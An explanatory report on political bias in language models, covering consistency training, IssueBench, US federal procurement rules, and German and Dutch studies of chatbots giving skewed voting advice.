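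The wording of the request also affects results on practical tasks, as it does on questionnaires. Grok 4.1 Fast had a sentiment consistency of 71 per cent when the request began "Argue that", but 18 per cent when it began "Tell me how".

### Training a model for consistency

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B to treat the two sides more evenly, using about 1,000 prompts:

1. They took about 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model kept about 500 with a clear left-right divide in American or Western politics.
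2. For the helpfulness half of the training, a language model wrote requests such as "Tell me how bad X is", where X was a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person.
3. For the framing half, each request was simply "Tell me about X". Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two sample answers for each topic that looked neutral but secretly favoured the left or the right.
4. Qwen answered the requests and Gemini scored the answers. In the helpfulness half, the reward ran from -4 for an outright refusal to +2 for a thoughtful, direct answer.
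5. The training algorithm then adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the framing half, Gemini judged where each answer fell between the two slanted samples and how useful it was. The reward was

reward = balance points × usefulness points

Each answer's score is its balance points multiplied by its usefulness points. For balance, an answer midway between the samples gets 4 points, one that leans slightly gets 2, and one that leans strongly gets 1. For usefulness, a substantive answer gets 3 points, a noncommittal one gets 1, and a broken one gets 0. A balanced and substantive answer therefore scores 12, a substantive one with a slight lean scores 6, and a balanced but noncommittal one scores 4. If the score measured only balance, the model could get full marks by being vague.

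The training never compares answers about one side with answers about the other. It relies on the samples to define the middle. If Gemini's right-wing samples were milder than its left-wing ones, the "balanced" point would be off-centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and have not tested samples written by people.

The rise from 82 to 98 per cent on Anthropic's test is the best evidence that the model learned something general, because those prompts are quite different from the training prompts. The policy score also moved towards the centre, from -8.1 to -5.0, although the training didn't include choosing between policies. In a reversal of the usual experiment, the researchers changed the model's work and its stated opinions moved too. This result comes from only one model, and it doesn't show that changing the model's opinions would have changed its work.

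Phan and colleagues claim that the training preserves overall helpfulness, but their evidence comes from political prompts. They report no scores for mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so the effect on other abilities is unknown. Refusals on Anthropic's test fell from 4 per cent to zero. This drop is good if all the requests were acceptable, but the reward also encourages the model to help with one-sided political material that a developer might want it to decline.

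A system prompt takes far fewer resources than training. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 a system prompt containing Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent.

### Writing requests from real chats

Users seldom ask a chatbot to explain how wrong Ronald Reagan is. IssueBench instead takes its political issues from real chats. Röttger and colleagues started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five chat collections. They removed prompts that were not in English or were on clearly unrelated subjects such as coding, then used GPT-4 to select 32,100 prompts about political issues. They used a program to group similar prompts and drew 212 issues from the groups.

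GPT-4 also found 8,700 prompts that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each prompt with a blank and removed any words that favoured a side, but kept the rest, including spelling mistakes, as in "write me a poeem about ___". IssueBench combines 3,916 of these templates with neutral, positive and negative versions of 212 issues, which gives 2,490,576 prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models from late 2024, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled the stance of each text the models wrote.

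On the neutral versions, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was positive on 67 issues, negative on 44 and neutral on 69. Some one-sidedness is welcome, since 25 of the issues concern crime or hateful ideologies. But the model also wrote very positively about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, two issues that divide Americans, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion.

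How the issues were worded may explain some of this contrast. "The ethics of abortion" leaves room for both sides, whereas "the reduction of carbon emissions" is a goal. But wording can't explain all of the contrast, because the largest model from each of the four families leaned against the death penalty even though the issue was worded as "the ethics of the death penalty".

The positive and negative versions form a paired-request test. GPT-4o mini wrote mostly positive texts on 167 issues when asked for positive ones, and mostly negative texts on 197 when asked for negative ones. The more often its texts on an issue's neutral version were purely positive, the less often it wrote a purely negative text on request (a correlation of -0.65 across issues). A model's slant when the user requests no side therefore predicts quite well where it will resist arguing the side a user does request. Part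 of this correlation must come from issues such as racism, which a model will condemn however the user frames them.

Röttger and colleagues compared the texts on 20 issues with the votes of Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith.com, a website where volunteers answer policy questions. They scored voters and texts on each issue by taking the share in favour minus the share against. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats, compared with 0.8 from Republicans. On the death penalty, Democrats scored -0.04 and the models about -0.5.

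This is good evidence of a shared lean on those issues, but it doesn't show how strong the lean is. A model that mildly favoured a policy in every text would score +1, the same as an electorate that supported it unanimously. The 20 issues may also not be representative of US politics.

The eight models wrote in similar ways. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the average difference between the stances of any two models was at most 0.02. They differed mainly on Chinese political issues, where Alibaba's Qwen was less critical than the others. Röttger (2025) reports that Grok and DeepSeek, which the team added later, also wrote much like the rest, though DeepSeek resembled Qwen on Chinese issues. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026), which tested models in English and Chinese, found that a model's origin also mattered for some American topics.

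If models take nearly the same stances when they write, there is very little variation in their writing for questionnaire scores to predict. But IssueBench's labels are broad, so two essays labeled "mostly positive" could still differ a lot in the framing that Phan and colleagues measure.

### US procurement rules

An executive order of July 2025 requires language models bought by US federal agencies to meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Contracts must include terms that hold suppliers to these principles, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget's December guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user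 prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Suppliers must show that their models comply. CDO Magazine lists training summaries, evaluation scores and ways for users to give feedback among the acceptable evidence, and says that agencies should not ask for a model's parameters. Agencies must also review existing contracts and, according to Government Executive (2025), update their internal policies by March 11, 2026.

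Neither principle specifies a test. The neutrality principle covers responses and outputs, so it could apply to questionnaire answers as well as to essays and summaries. It allows one-sided essays that users request, but does not address models that write better essays for one party than for the other. It also prohibits intentional slant, but testing a model's outputs cannot establish what its developer intended.

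Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves. The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. According to Phan and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.5 scores 90 per cent on Anthropic's test and 38 per cent on sentiment consistency, and either could count as an evaluation score.

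## Voting advice in Germany

Researchers have had many language models fill in the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official party questionnaire. The models' answers usually match left-wing parties best and the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) worst. But when one model advised thousands of real voters, it recommended the AfD about one and a half times as often as a simple matching formula did.

### How the Wahl-O-Mat computes a match

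Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has published a Wahl-O-Mat before every major election since 2002. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A team that includes political scientists, statisticians and young voters writes the statements. The version for the 2025 federal election had 38, including one on raising the minimum wage to 15 euros. Each party answers "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" in advance and can add a short justification. Voters answer the same statements, can make the most important ones count double, and get a ranking of the parties they chose to compare.

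In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) worked out the scoring from the website's script. Identical answers earn one point, opposite answers earn none, and "neutral" paired with either "agree" or "disagree" earns half a point.

agreement = 100 × points earned / points available

Suppose a voter agrees with the first of three statements, disagrees with the second and is neutral on the third, while a party agrees with the first, is neutral on the second and disagrees with the third. Their answers score 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 points out of 3, or 67 per cent agreement. If the first statement counted double, the score would be 3 points out of 4, or 75 per cent.

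Someone who answers "neutral" to everything gets at least 50 per cent agreement with every party, because a neutral answer always earns at least half a point. A model can therefore reach 50 per cent agreement with the AfD by giving the party's answer half the time or by always answering "neutral".

### Agreement by party and model size

Exler and colleagues had seven open models answer the 2025 statements in German and English. The table shows the percentage agreement with each party for the German answers, with the smallest models first. The SPD is centre-left, the FDP is economically liberal, and the CDU/CSU is the centre-right alliance.

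| Model | Die Linke | SPD | Greens | FDP | CDU/CSU | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59 | 63 | 58 | 51 | 53 | 50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 63 | 62 | 59 | 47 | 46 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68 | 70 | 67 | 53 | 51 | 38 |
| Simplescaling S1 32B | 64 | 63 | 68 | 54 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 71 | 70 | 72 | 45 | 46 | 38 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72 | 71 | 71 | 49 | 47 | 34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 66 | 74 | 41 | 39 | 26 |

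In both languages, every model agreed more with each of the three left-leaning parties than with any of the three right-leaning ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Exler and colleagues put this on a single scale by giving each party seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to a model's agreement with it, then averaging the seats' positions from Die Linke at one end to the AfD at the other. The average was 9 per cent left of the middle for the smallest models, 14 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter models and 22 per cent for the largest.

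That scale follows the seating order in the Bundestag, the German parliament. The Greens sit in the middle of the five parties, so a model that agreed only with them would count as perfectly centrist.

Larger models may show a stronger slant partly because they take sides more often. Mistral 7B answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements, so its agreement with the twelve parties in the full study stayed between 51 and 59 per cent. But this can't explain the difference between the two Llama 3 models in English, because neither gave any neutral answers. Both agreed more with Die Linke than with the AfD, by 25 percentage points for the smaller model and 54 for the larger. The smaller model may still have answered more randomly, which would also pull its scores towards the middle.

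Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), who also worked on the later study, found a similar pattern in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave five open models the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election and began the models' replies with the words "My opinion in one word:" to force a short answer. In German, Llama 3 70B agreed 88 per cent with the Greens and 21 per cent with the AfD, while Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B agreed no more than 75 per cent with any party. In English, Llama 2 7B answered neutrally so consistently that the Wahl-O-Mat could not return a result.

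Commercial models gave similar answers. Dormuth and colleagues gave GPT-4o each of the 2025 statements five times. Its answers agreed 81 per cent with Die Linke, 80 per cent with the Greens, 75 per cent with the SPD, 48 per cent with the CDU/CSU and 27 per cent with the AfD. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe tested ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek on the same questionnaire. They presented each statement 100 times, according to SCE, the entrepreneurship centre of Munich University of Applied Sciences. The answers were mostly centre-left and agreed especially often with the Greens.

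### Models that answer "neutral"

*GermanPartiesQA*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), covers the widest range of statements, 418 from one federal and ten state elections. The researchers scored six commercial models by the Wahl-O-Mat rule, then again counting only exact matches. Comparing the two scores shows how much of a model's apparent moderation comes from neutral answers.

By the Wahl-O-Mat rule, Claude 3 Sonnet looked fairly moderate, with 63.4 per cent agreement with the Greens and 45.8 per cent with the AfD. Its exact matches were only 27.0 and 5.5 per cent. A half match adds half a point to the first score and nothing to the second, so the share of half matches is twice the difference between the scores. The remaining answers must be outright contradictions:

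contradictions = 100 - exact matches - 2 × (Wahl-O-Mat score - exact matches)

By this measure, Claude 3 Sonnet contradicted the Greens on less than 1 per cent of the statements and the AfD on about 14 per cent. It seldom took a clear side, but when it did, it almost never contradicted the Greens. GPT-4o took sides far more often, but its opinions leaned the same way. It contradicted the Greens on about 9 per cent of the statements and the AfD on about 50 per cent.

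### What models know about the parties

Good voting advice also requires accurate information about the parties' positions. Batzner and colleagues tested models on this by asking whether each party had answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to each statement, counting only exact matches. The models' accuracy was limited, and particularly low for the SPD and the CDU/CSU. GPT-4o did best and Cohere's Command did worst.

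The weak results for the two big centrist parties make sense. A model can predict many of the AfD's answers just from the party being far right, but a party's position near the centre is much less informative. The test is also strict, because a model that answers "agree" when a party chose "neutral" gets no credit. Still, these two parties compete for voters with parties to their left and right, so mistakes about them could easily change a recommendation.

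Giving a model the parties' manifestos does not fully solve the problem. Dormuth and colleagues tested Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and searches party documents before answering. They asked it about five parties' positions on the 38 statements, and 25 per cent of its answers differed from the parties' own. Most of the differences involved a neutral answer, but 5.5 per cent of all answers were the opposite of the party's position. A second tool, Wahlweise, was wrong more than half the time.

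The FDP had agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat answered that the party might oppose this, a plausible but mistaken inference from its support for climate-friendly technology. Wahl.Chat also gave opposite accounts of the AfD's position on facial recognition at railway stations in response to two wordings of the question.

If Wahl.Chat's overall error rates applied to one party, about seven of the party's 38 answers would be half wrong and two would be completely wrong. If every error moved the match in the same direction, a voter's agreement with the party would be off by about 15 percentage points. Many errors would cancel out in practice, but even a much smaller shift could change which of two similar parties ranks higher.

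The errors also varied by party. Wahl.Chat differed from the Greens' own answers in 32 per cent of cases but from the AfD's in only 21 per cent. A model with no political preference could therefore still give voters uneven advice.

### Matching a voter on three issues

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested voting advice directly, using a survey taken after Germany's 2025 federal election. They kept the 6,022 respondents who said they had voted. Each had given a position from 1 to 11 on three issues and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. On the scales given to the model, high numbers meant lower taxes with fewer social services, tighter limits on immigration, and putting economic growth before climate protection.

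The researchers gave these numbers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should vote for. They left out the person's age and education. They also gave Gemini no party positions, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. It is unclear whether Gemini received each person's past vote. Atkinson and Saproza write that they gave it only policy preferences and priorities, but they also list the vote among the columns they kept when preparing the files.

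For comparison, Atkinson and Saproza calculated the best match with a formula. They took the positions of seven parties from the 2024 Chapel Hill survey, in which political scientists place European parties on numerical scales. The formula measures *congruence*, or how closely a party matches a voter:

congruence = -Σ w|x - z|

x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position and w is the importance the voter gives the issue. For each issue, the formula multiplies the distance between the two positions by the importance. It then adds up the three results (Σ) and puts a minus sign in front. A perfect match scores zero, and the party closest to zero is the best match.

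The table gives an example with an invented voter and two invented parties. The last two columns show how much each issue lowers each party's score.

| Issue | Voter | Importance | Party A | Party B | A loses | B loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Immigration | 10 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| Climate and growth | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | | | | 18 | 14 |

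Party B wins with -14 against -18, although party A matches the voter exactly on climate. If the voter rated immigration's importance at 2 instead of 5, party A would win with -9 against -11, and at 3 the parties would tie at -12. The voter's opinions are the same in all three cases, so the recommendation depends heavily on how important the voter rates immigration.

### The recommendations

Gemini recommended the AfD to 29 per cent of the voters. The AfD was the best match under the formula for 19 per cent (20 per cent in the paper's conclusion). Just under 15 per cent of the sample said they had voted for it. Gemini recommended Die Linke to under 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the formula. It also rarely recommended the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW), a new party that combines left-wing economics with strict views on immigration.

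The comparison with the formula is more useful than the one with actual votes. People vote for many reasons besides these three issues, and some AfD voters may not have admitted their choice, since the party won 20.8 per cent in the election, well above its share in the survey. These problems should matter little for the comparison with the formula, which used the same three positions and importance ratings as Gemini. Even if Gemini's input also included the past votes, following them would have lowered the AfD's share.

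Gemini and the formula chose the same party for 68 per cent of voters. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP. Gemini recommended the SPD to most of the voters it moved away from Die Linke. Atkinson and Saproza note that Gemini usually chose a party from the same side of politics as the formula did, though it moved a sizeable group from the SPD to the CDU/CSU.

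For just over half of the respondents, Gemini recommended a party that matched their views on these three issues more closely than the party they had voted for. For just over a third, it recommended the party they had voted for, and for just over 12 per cent, it recommended a worse match. The average gain was 7.84 points of congruence, or about one and a half steps on the 11-step scale for an issue of the highest importance.

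Atkinson and Saproza estimate that the gain was 43 per cent higher for voters with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32 per cent higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Gemini did not come significantly closer to the formula's best match for the least interested or least educated voters, so their larger gains probably reflect how poorly their actual choices matched their positions on the three issues.

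These gains are a reason to offer voters a matching tool, but not necessarily a language model. The formula always picks the party with the highest congruence, so it can never do worse than a person's actual vote on this measure. Gemini's advantage is that people already use chatbots, whereas traditional voting advice applications mostly attract young, educated people who are interested in politics.

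### Why Gemini recommended the AfD so often

Chance can't explain the pattern. When the researchers repeated the whole test, 85 per cent of voters got the same recommendation and each party's total share was almost unchanged. The other 15 per cent got different advice, which is a problem for anyone who asks only once.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training text than smaller parties do. This could help explain why Gemini seldom recommended Die Linke and the BSW. It is a poor explanation for the voters who moved from the CDU/CSU to the AfD, because the CDU/CSU is also well known. Researchers could test the idea by replacing the parties' names with letters and giving Gemini their positions. If the AfD's extra share disappeared, the cause would be the names or what Gemini had learned about the parties.

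Gemini may also place the parties differently from the experts. Suppose the invented voter rates immigration's importance at 2, so party A should win. If a model wrongly places party A at 5 on immigration instead of 7, party A's score falls from -9 to -13 and party B wins. Similarly, a model that placed the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than the experts do would recommend the AfD to some voters who should be matched with the CDU/CSU.

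This explanation is plausible given how badly the models in *GermanPartiesQA* did on the CDU/CSU's positions, although none of them was a Gemini model. When Batzner and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet play the AfD's parliamentary leader, the answers still matched the CDU/CSU and the FDP better than the AfD. A model that rated the AfD as more moderate than it is would also recommend it to too many centre-right voters. Asking Gemini to place all seven parties on the three scales, then putting its answers into the formula, would show how much of the gap comes from where it places the parties.

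Alternatively, Gemini may give immigration more weight than the voters did. As the invented voter shows, the extra weight can turn a centre-right match into a far-right one. But it doesn't easily explain the move from Die Linke to the SPD. The SPD is more cautious on immigration than Die Linke, so extra weight on the issue should help Die Linke with voters who want easier immigration.

Gemini might also prefer parties that argue strongly for the voter's side over parties whose positions are closest to the voter's, which political scientists call *directional voting*. This would explain why Gemini chose the AfD over the CDU/CSU, but it should also have led Gemini to choose Die Linke over the SPD. It chose the SPD instead. Any single explanation has to account for Gemini choosing the more radical party on the right and the more moderate one on the left.

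A data error could cause this. In the paper's table of survey questions, 11 on the tax scale means more services and higher taxes, but in the prompt it means lower taxes and fewer services. According to a footnote, the researchers reversed the scale, presumably before they gave the data to Gemini. If the files still had the original numbers, Gemini would have read everyone's tax position backwards. Supporters of Die Linke would have looked less left-wing, and people who wanted generous services and little immigration would have looked more like AfD voters than BSW voters. The high agreement with the formula makes this mistake unlikely, but publishing the files would rule it out.

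### One model, three issues and batches of 20

The test used only Gemini 3 Flash, so the tilt towards the AfD may be specific to that model. A Dutch test, covered in the next section, compared several chatbots.

Three issues are also far fewer than the Wahl-O-Mat's 38. They leave out rents, pensions and military support for Ukraine, any of which could change a voter's best match. The BSW is hard to match fairly without Ukraine, since its opposition to weapons deliveries is one of its best-known positions. The result shows how Gemini handles these three issues and may not hold for a longer list.

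Gemini handled the voters in files of 20, which may have affected its advice. With 20 rows to fill in, a model might take a shortcut, such as recommending the AfD whenever the immigration number is high. One person's numbers could also influence the advice for the next. The paper reports 354 files of 20, which would make 7,080 people, more than the 6,022 voters but fewer than the 7,337 people in the whole survey. Running a few hundred voters one at a time would show whether batching changed the advice.

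The prompt also asked for a single party name and nothing else. In a normal chat, a user would describe their views in words, and the model could suggest several parties, explain its choice or decline to recommend one. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, although Atkinson and Saproza report that the models they tried usually recommended one when pressed. In a conversation, the user could notice a wrong claim about a party, but the model would also have more opportunity to persuade them.

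### Left-leaning answers and right-leaning advice

The main differences between Gemini's advice and the formula are all shifts to the right. Gemini's advice moved voters from the CDU/CSU and the FDP to the AfD, from Die Linke to the SPD, and from the SPD to the CDU/CSU. It also moved a sizeable share of the BSW's voters to the AfD. Someone who had seen only the Wahl-O-Mat scores would probably have expected a model to steer undecided voters towards the Greens or the SPD.

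But Atkinson and Saproza did not give Gemini 3 Flash the Wahl-O-Mat, and none of the German questionnaire studies described above tested it. Earlier Gemini models scored well to the left on the Political Compass Test, so Gemini 3 Flash may well lean left too. If it does, its stated opinions would be a poor guide to the direction of its advice; otherwise, the German results do not conflict.

A left-leaning model's opinions could even lead it to give this kind of advice. If it treated its own views as the centre, it would place most voters further right than they are. It would mistake someone with moderately strict views on immigration for an AfD voter, and a supporter of Die Linke for a Social Democrat. This would fit the shifts on both the left and the right, which most of the other explanations don't. However, nobody has tested it, and the 26 models that rated news articles mostly erred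 in the other direction, placing articles further left than their labels.

Researchers could test this by asking several models to fill in the Wahl-O-Mat, place the same voters on a left-right scale and recommend a party to each voter. If the models with the most left-wing answers also placed voters furthest to the right and recommended the AfD most often, their Wahl-O-Mat answers would predict their advice, but in the opposite direction from what most people would expect.

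## Voting advice in the Netherlands

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked four chatbots to advise invented voters. The chatbots mostly recommended one of two large parties, one on the left and one on the right, and almost never recommended some of the smaller parties. A political questionnaire measures an overall lean to one side, and such a lean would not produce this pattern.

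### Voters with a known best match

In *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. It built simulated voters from the statements in two established voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Each asks about 30 questions. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat started as an adaptation of StemWijzer.

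Since the parties' positions on these statements are public, a researcher can invent a voter who gives a particular party's answers. If the voter's answers match those of the Christian Democrats (CDA), an accurate adviser should put the CDA first. The authority asked each chatbot for the three best parties for each profile, then checked the advice against the party whose answers the profile copied. This test is cleaner than the German one with Gemini, where the best match depended on a formula and on experts' estimates of the parties' positions.

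Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports about 1,500 profiles, while Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025) reports 200 for each party in parliament, or 3,000 for the fifteen parties that won seats in 2023. The two figures would be consistent if each voting tool supplied 100 profiles per party, or 1,500 per tool. According to Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the profiles represented the centrist parties evenly.

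### Two parties in more than half the answers

Each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, so an accurate adviser would put each party first about 6.7 per cent of the time. The table compares that share with the authority's results for four parties. The PVV is Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom, GroenLinks-PvdA is an alliance of the Greens and Labour, and ChristenUnie is a small Christian party.

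| Party | Share of first recommendations | Compared with an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| PVV | about 30% | 4.5 times |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | about 25% | 3.8 times |
| CDA | 1.3% | one fifth |
| ChristenUnie | 0.3% | less than one twentieth |

The figures for the two large parties come from DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). They seem to have been rounded down, because Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) puts the parties' combined share at over 56 per cent. The two parties' own profiles would account for only about 13 per cent. At least 43 per cent of all first recommendations therefore named one of these two parties for a profile that belonged to neither.

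The CDA did even worse than its low share suggests. At most about one in five CDA profiles could have received the right advice, even if every CDA recommendation went to a CDA profile. For ChristenUnie, the limit was about one in 22. The authority also reports that the farmers' party BBB, the strict Protestant SGP and DENK, which has many supporters from migrant families, almost never came first, even when a profile matched them exactly.

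One chatbot ranked one of the two large parties first in over 80 per cent of its answers, but that chatbot alone can't explain the result. If all four chatbots answered equally often, the other three must have averaged about 48 per cent, still more than three times the accurate share.

Some mismatches may not be mistakes, because neighbouring parties agree on most issues. Suppose two parties differ on only 4 of 30 statements. An invented voter who gives the first party's answers except on three of those four agrees with the first party on 27 statements and with the second on 29. If the authority varied the profiles in this way, some would have fitted a neighbour better. But this should produce mismatches in both directions between similar parties, and the chatbots mostly sent voters to the larger one.

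### Why a left-right score misses the pattern

The next table uses invented data to show how an average can hide this kind of slant. Five parties have positions from -2 (left) to +2 (right), and 20 of 100 voters match each party. Each cell shows how many voters an adviser sends to a party.

| Adviser | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
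| Tilted left | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | -0.5 |
| Drawn to two parties | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The last adviser recommends the wrong party to at least 60 voters, while the left-tilted one may do so for as few as 15. Yet the last adviser has the same average as the accurate one. A questionnaire score is a single number, like this average, so it could at best predict the tilt in the second row. It gives no reason to expect advice that moves some voters left and others right.

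In the actual results, the PVV came first more often than GroenLinks-PvdA, by about five points. This gap doesn't show a tilt to the right, because it depends on how many of the 15 parties are on each side. If more of the profiles came from right-wing parties than from left-wing ones, an adviser that sent every right-wing voter to the PVV and every left-wing voter to GroenLinks-PvdA would recommend the PVV more often, even though it treated both sides the same way.

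Several of the neglected parties also don't fit on a single left-right line. ChristenUnie combines generous social policy with conservative views on abortion and euthanasia. DENK is left-wing on the economy and discrimination but more conservative on some moral questions. Kieskompas can show such combinations because it places parties on two axes, one economic and one from progressive to conservative. An adviser that reduced each profile to "left" or "right" would lose the answers that distinguish these parties from others.

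The chatbots' advice is better described as concentrated on two parties, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, than as a general move to the extremes. The authority calls the result more polarised as well as simpler, which is true for a CDA voter whom a chatbot directs to the PVV. But GroenLinks-PvdA is not the most left-wing party on every issue, so a Socialist Party voter sent there might get a party that is more moderate on economics.

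### Prominence, knowledge and coarse matching

*Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, says that the authority blamed the way the chatbots work and did not accuse them of deliberate bias. According to the authority, they rely on training data that nobody can verify and on information from the internet that may be wrong or out of date.

Prominence probably doesn't fully explain why the chatbots put the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA first so often. Forecasters expected these two parties to win the most seats, and a model trained on more text about them may be more likely to recommend them. But the liberal-conservative VVD had led the government for almost 14 years until 2024 and won 24 seats in 2023, one fewer than GroenLinks-PvdA, and the chatbots put it first much less often. They also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although that right-wing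 party was young, had won only one seat in 2023 and had received comparatively little media coverage.

The CDA is harder to use as evidence. Polls showed it closing in on the leaders by October 2025, so recent news coverage should have helped it. But the CDA won only five seats in 2023, and a model trained mostly on older text might still treat it as a minor party.

A lack of information about the smallest parties could explain why chatbots neglect them. A chatbot that can't identify the SGP's position on most of the statements can't match the party with a voter who shares its views. The German tests suggest the problem may extend to larger parties, since the models there did badly on the SPD and the CDU/CSU. JA21 again doesn't fit this explanation well, because there is less text about it to learn from.

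Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project at the authority, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick a party that "seems like a safe choice" for one end of the spectrum and may fail to separate parties with similar views. Such coarse matching best explains the results. A chatbot could classify a profile as broadly conservative and name a typical conservative party without comparing them statement by statement. The differences between the VVD and the PVV would then not affect its answer, even if it could describe them. Prominence probably helps determine which party counts as typical.

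The German results only partly fit this account. Gemini moved Die Linke supporters to the larger SPD, as expected, but it also moved CDU/CSU voters to the smaller AfD.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the chatbots all the parties' answers along with the voter's. If the CDA profiles then received the right advice, the chatbots had lacked information about the parties' positions. If the PVV still came first, the problem would be in the matching, and hiding the parties' names would show whether prominence contributed. Because the authority asked for three parties, the second and third places are also evidence. If the CDA regularly came second, that would suggest the chatbot identified the match but ranked a more typical party above it. Its absence from the top three would suggest the chatbot had not identified the match.

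### Local parties in March 2026

The authority tested chatbots again around the municipal elections of March 2026, where many parties stand in only one town. The chatbots recommended local parties less often than national ones. According to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, on Beeble's company blog, the test covered five models, and less than 1 per cent of the advice named a specific local party. That figure is second-hand and may be inaccurate, but local parties together won roughly a third of the vote in the 2022 municipal elections, so any share near 1 per cent would be a serious distortion.

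Lack of knowledge is a more convincing explanation here than for the national election. A model's training data may include thousands of articles about the PVV and almost nothing about a party that campaigns on parking and housing in one municipality. The model may also answer as if a national party's local branch shares the national programme, although the branch may differ on a local road or an asylum shelter.

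Some websites had meanwhile built their own voting aids on language models. In answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a minister called such tools unreliable and named keus.nl, which is based on Anthropic's Claude. The minister said they don't use expert-checked election information or local programmes, so their answers can look good but be wrong. The same document cites a report by the broadcaster RTV Utrecht that one voting aid recommended parties that weren't standing. Both the authority and the association of Dutch municipalities advised against using these tools.

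### How many voters would ask

The distortion matters more if many people seek this advice. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports results from the LISS panel, a long-running survey of Dutch households. The table shows how likely people in three age groups said they were to ask AI for voting advice.

| Age | Likely | Might | Not likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
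| 35 to 54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

AlgoSoc, the research programme behind the survey, sums this up as one in ten Dutch people. These figures are for intentions, so they don't show how many people asked a chatbot for voting advice or followed it. Use of chatbots for news was lower, at 11 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 and 5 per cent of the whole population, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

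Even modest use of chatbots for voting advice could affect the result. The Dutch parliament has 150 seats, so one seat takes about 0.67 per cent of the vote. If one in ten voters asked a chatbot and one in ten of those switched to the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA because of the answer, 1 per cent of the vote would move, enough for about one and a half seats.

Many voters are also open to advice shortly before they vote. The University of Amsterdam's *Belangrijkste bevindingen rapport Veelstemmig* (2026), a study of the 2025 election, found that 40 per cent chose their party in the last few days or on election day. Many voters cared about housing and health care, but many could not tell which party stood most clearly for those issues. The centrist-liberal D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, became the largest party. This shows how far the chatbots' recommendations were from the voters' choices,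 but not that the advice was wrong, because an adviser should match a voter's views rather than forecast the winner.

### Refusal or regulated advice

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Van der Burgt compares requests for such advice with requests about improvised weapons, which chatbots already decline. He also argues that nobody outside the companies can see why a chatbot recommends a particular party, whereas anyone can check how StemWijzer or Kieskompas reached a match. Providers had said that they were taking measures against voting advice, but the authority found that these often failed. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) analysed chatbots in Denmark and similarly concluded that they tend to favour certain parties and are unsuitable for election advice.

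The case for chatbots refusing to give voting advice is strong in Dutch national elections. Voters lose little, because a chatbot can send them to two free tools that already give such advice. They would lose more in a municipality with no such tool, but a chatbot is also likely to have the least information about the parties there.

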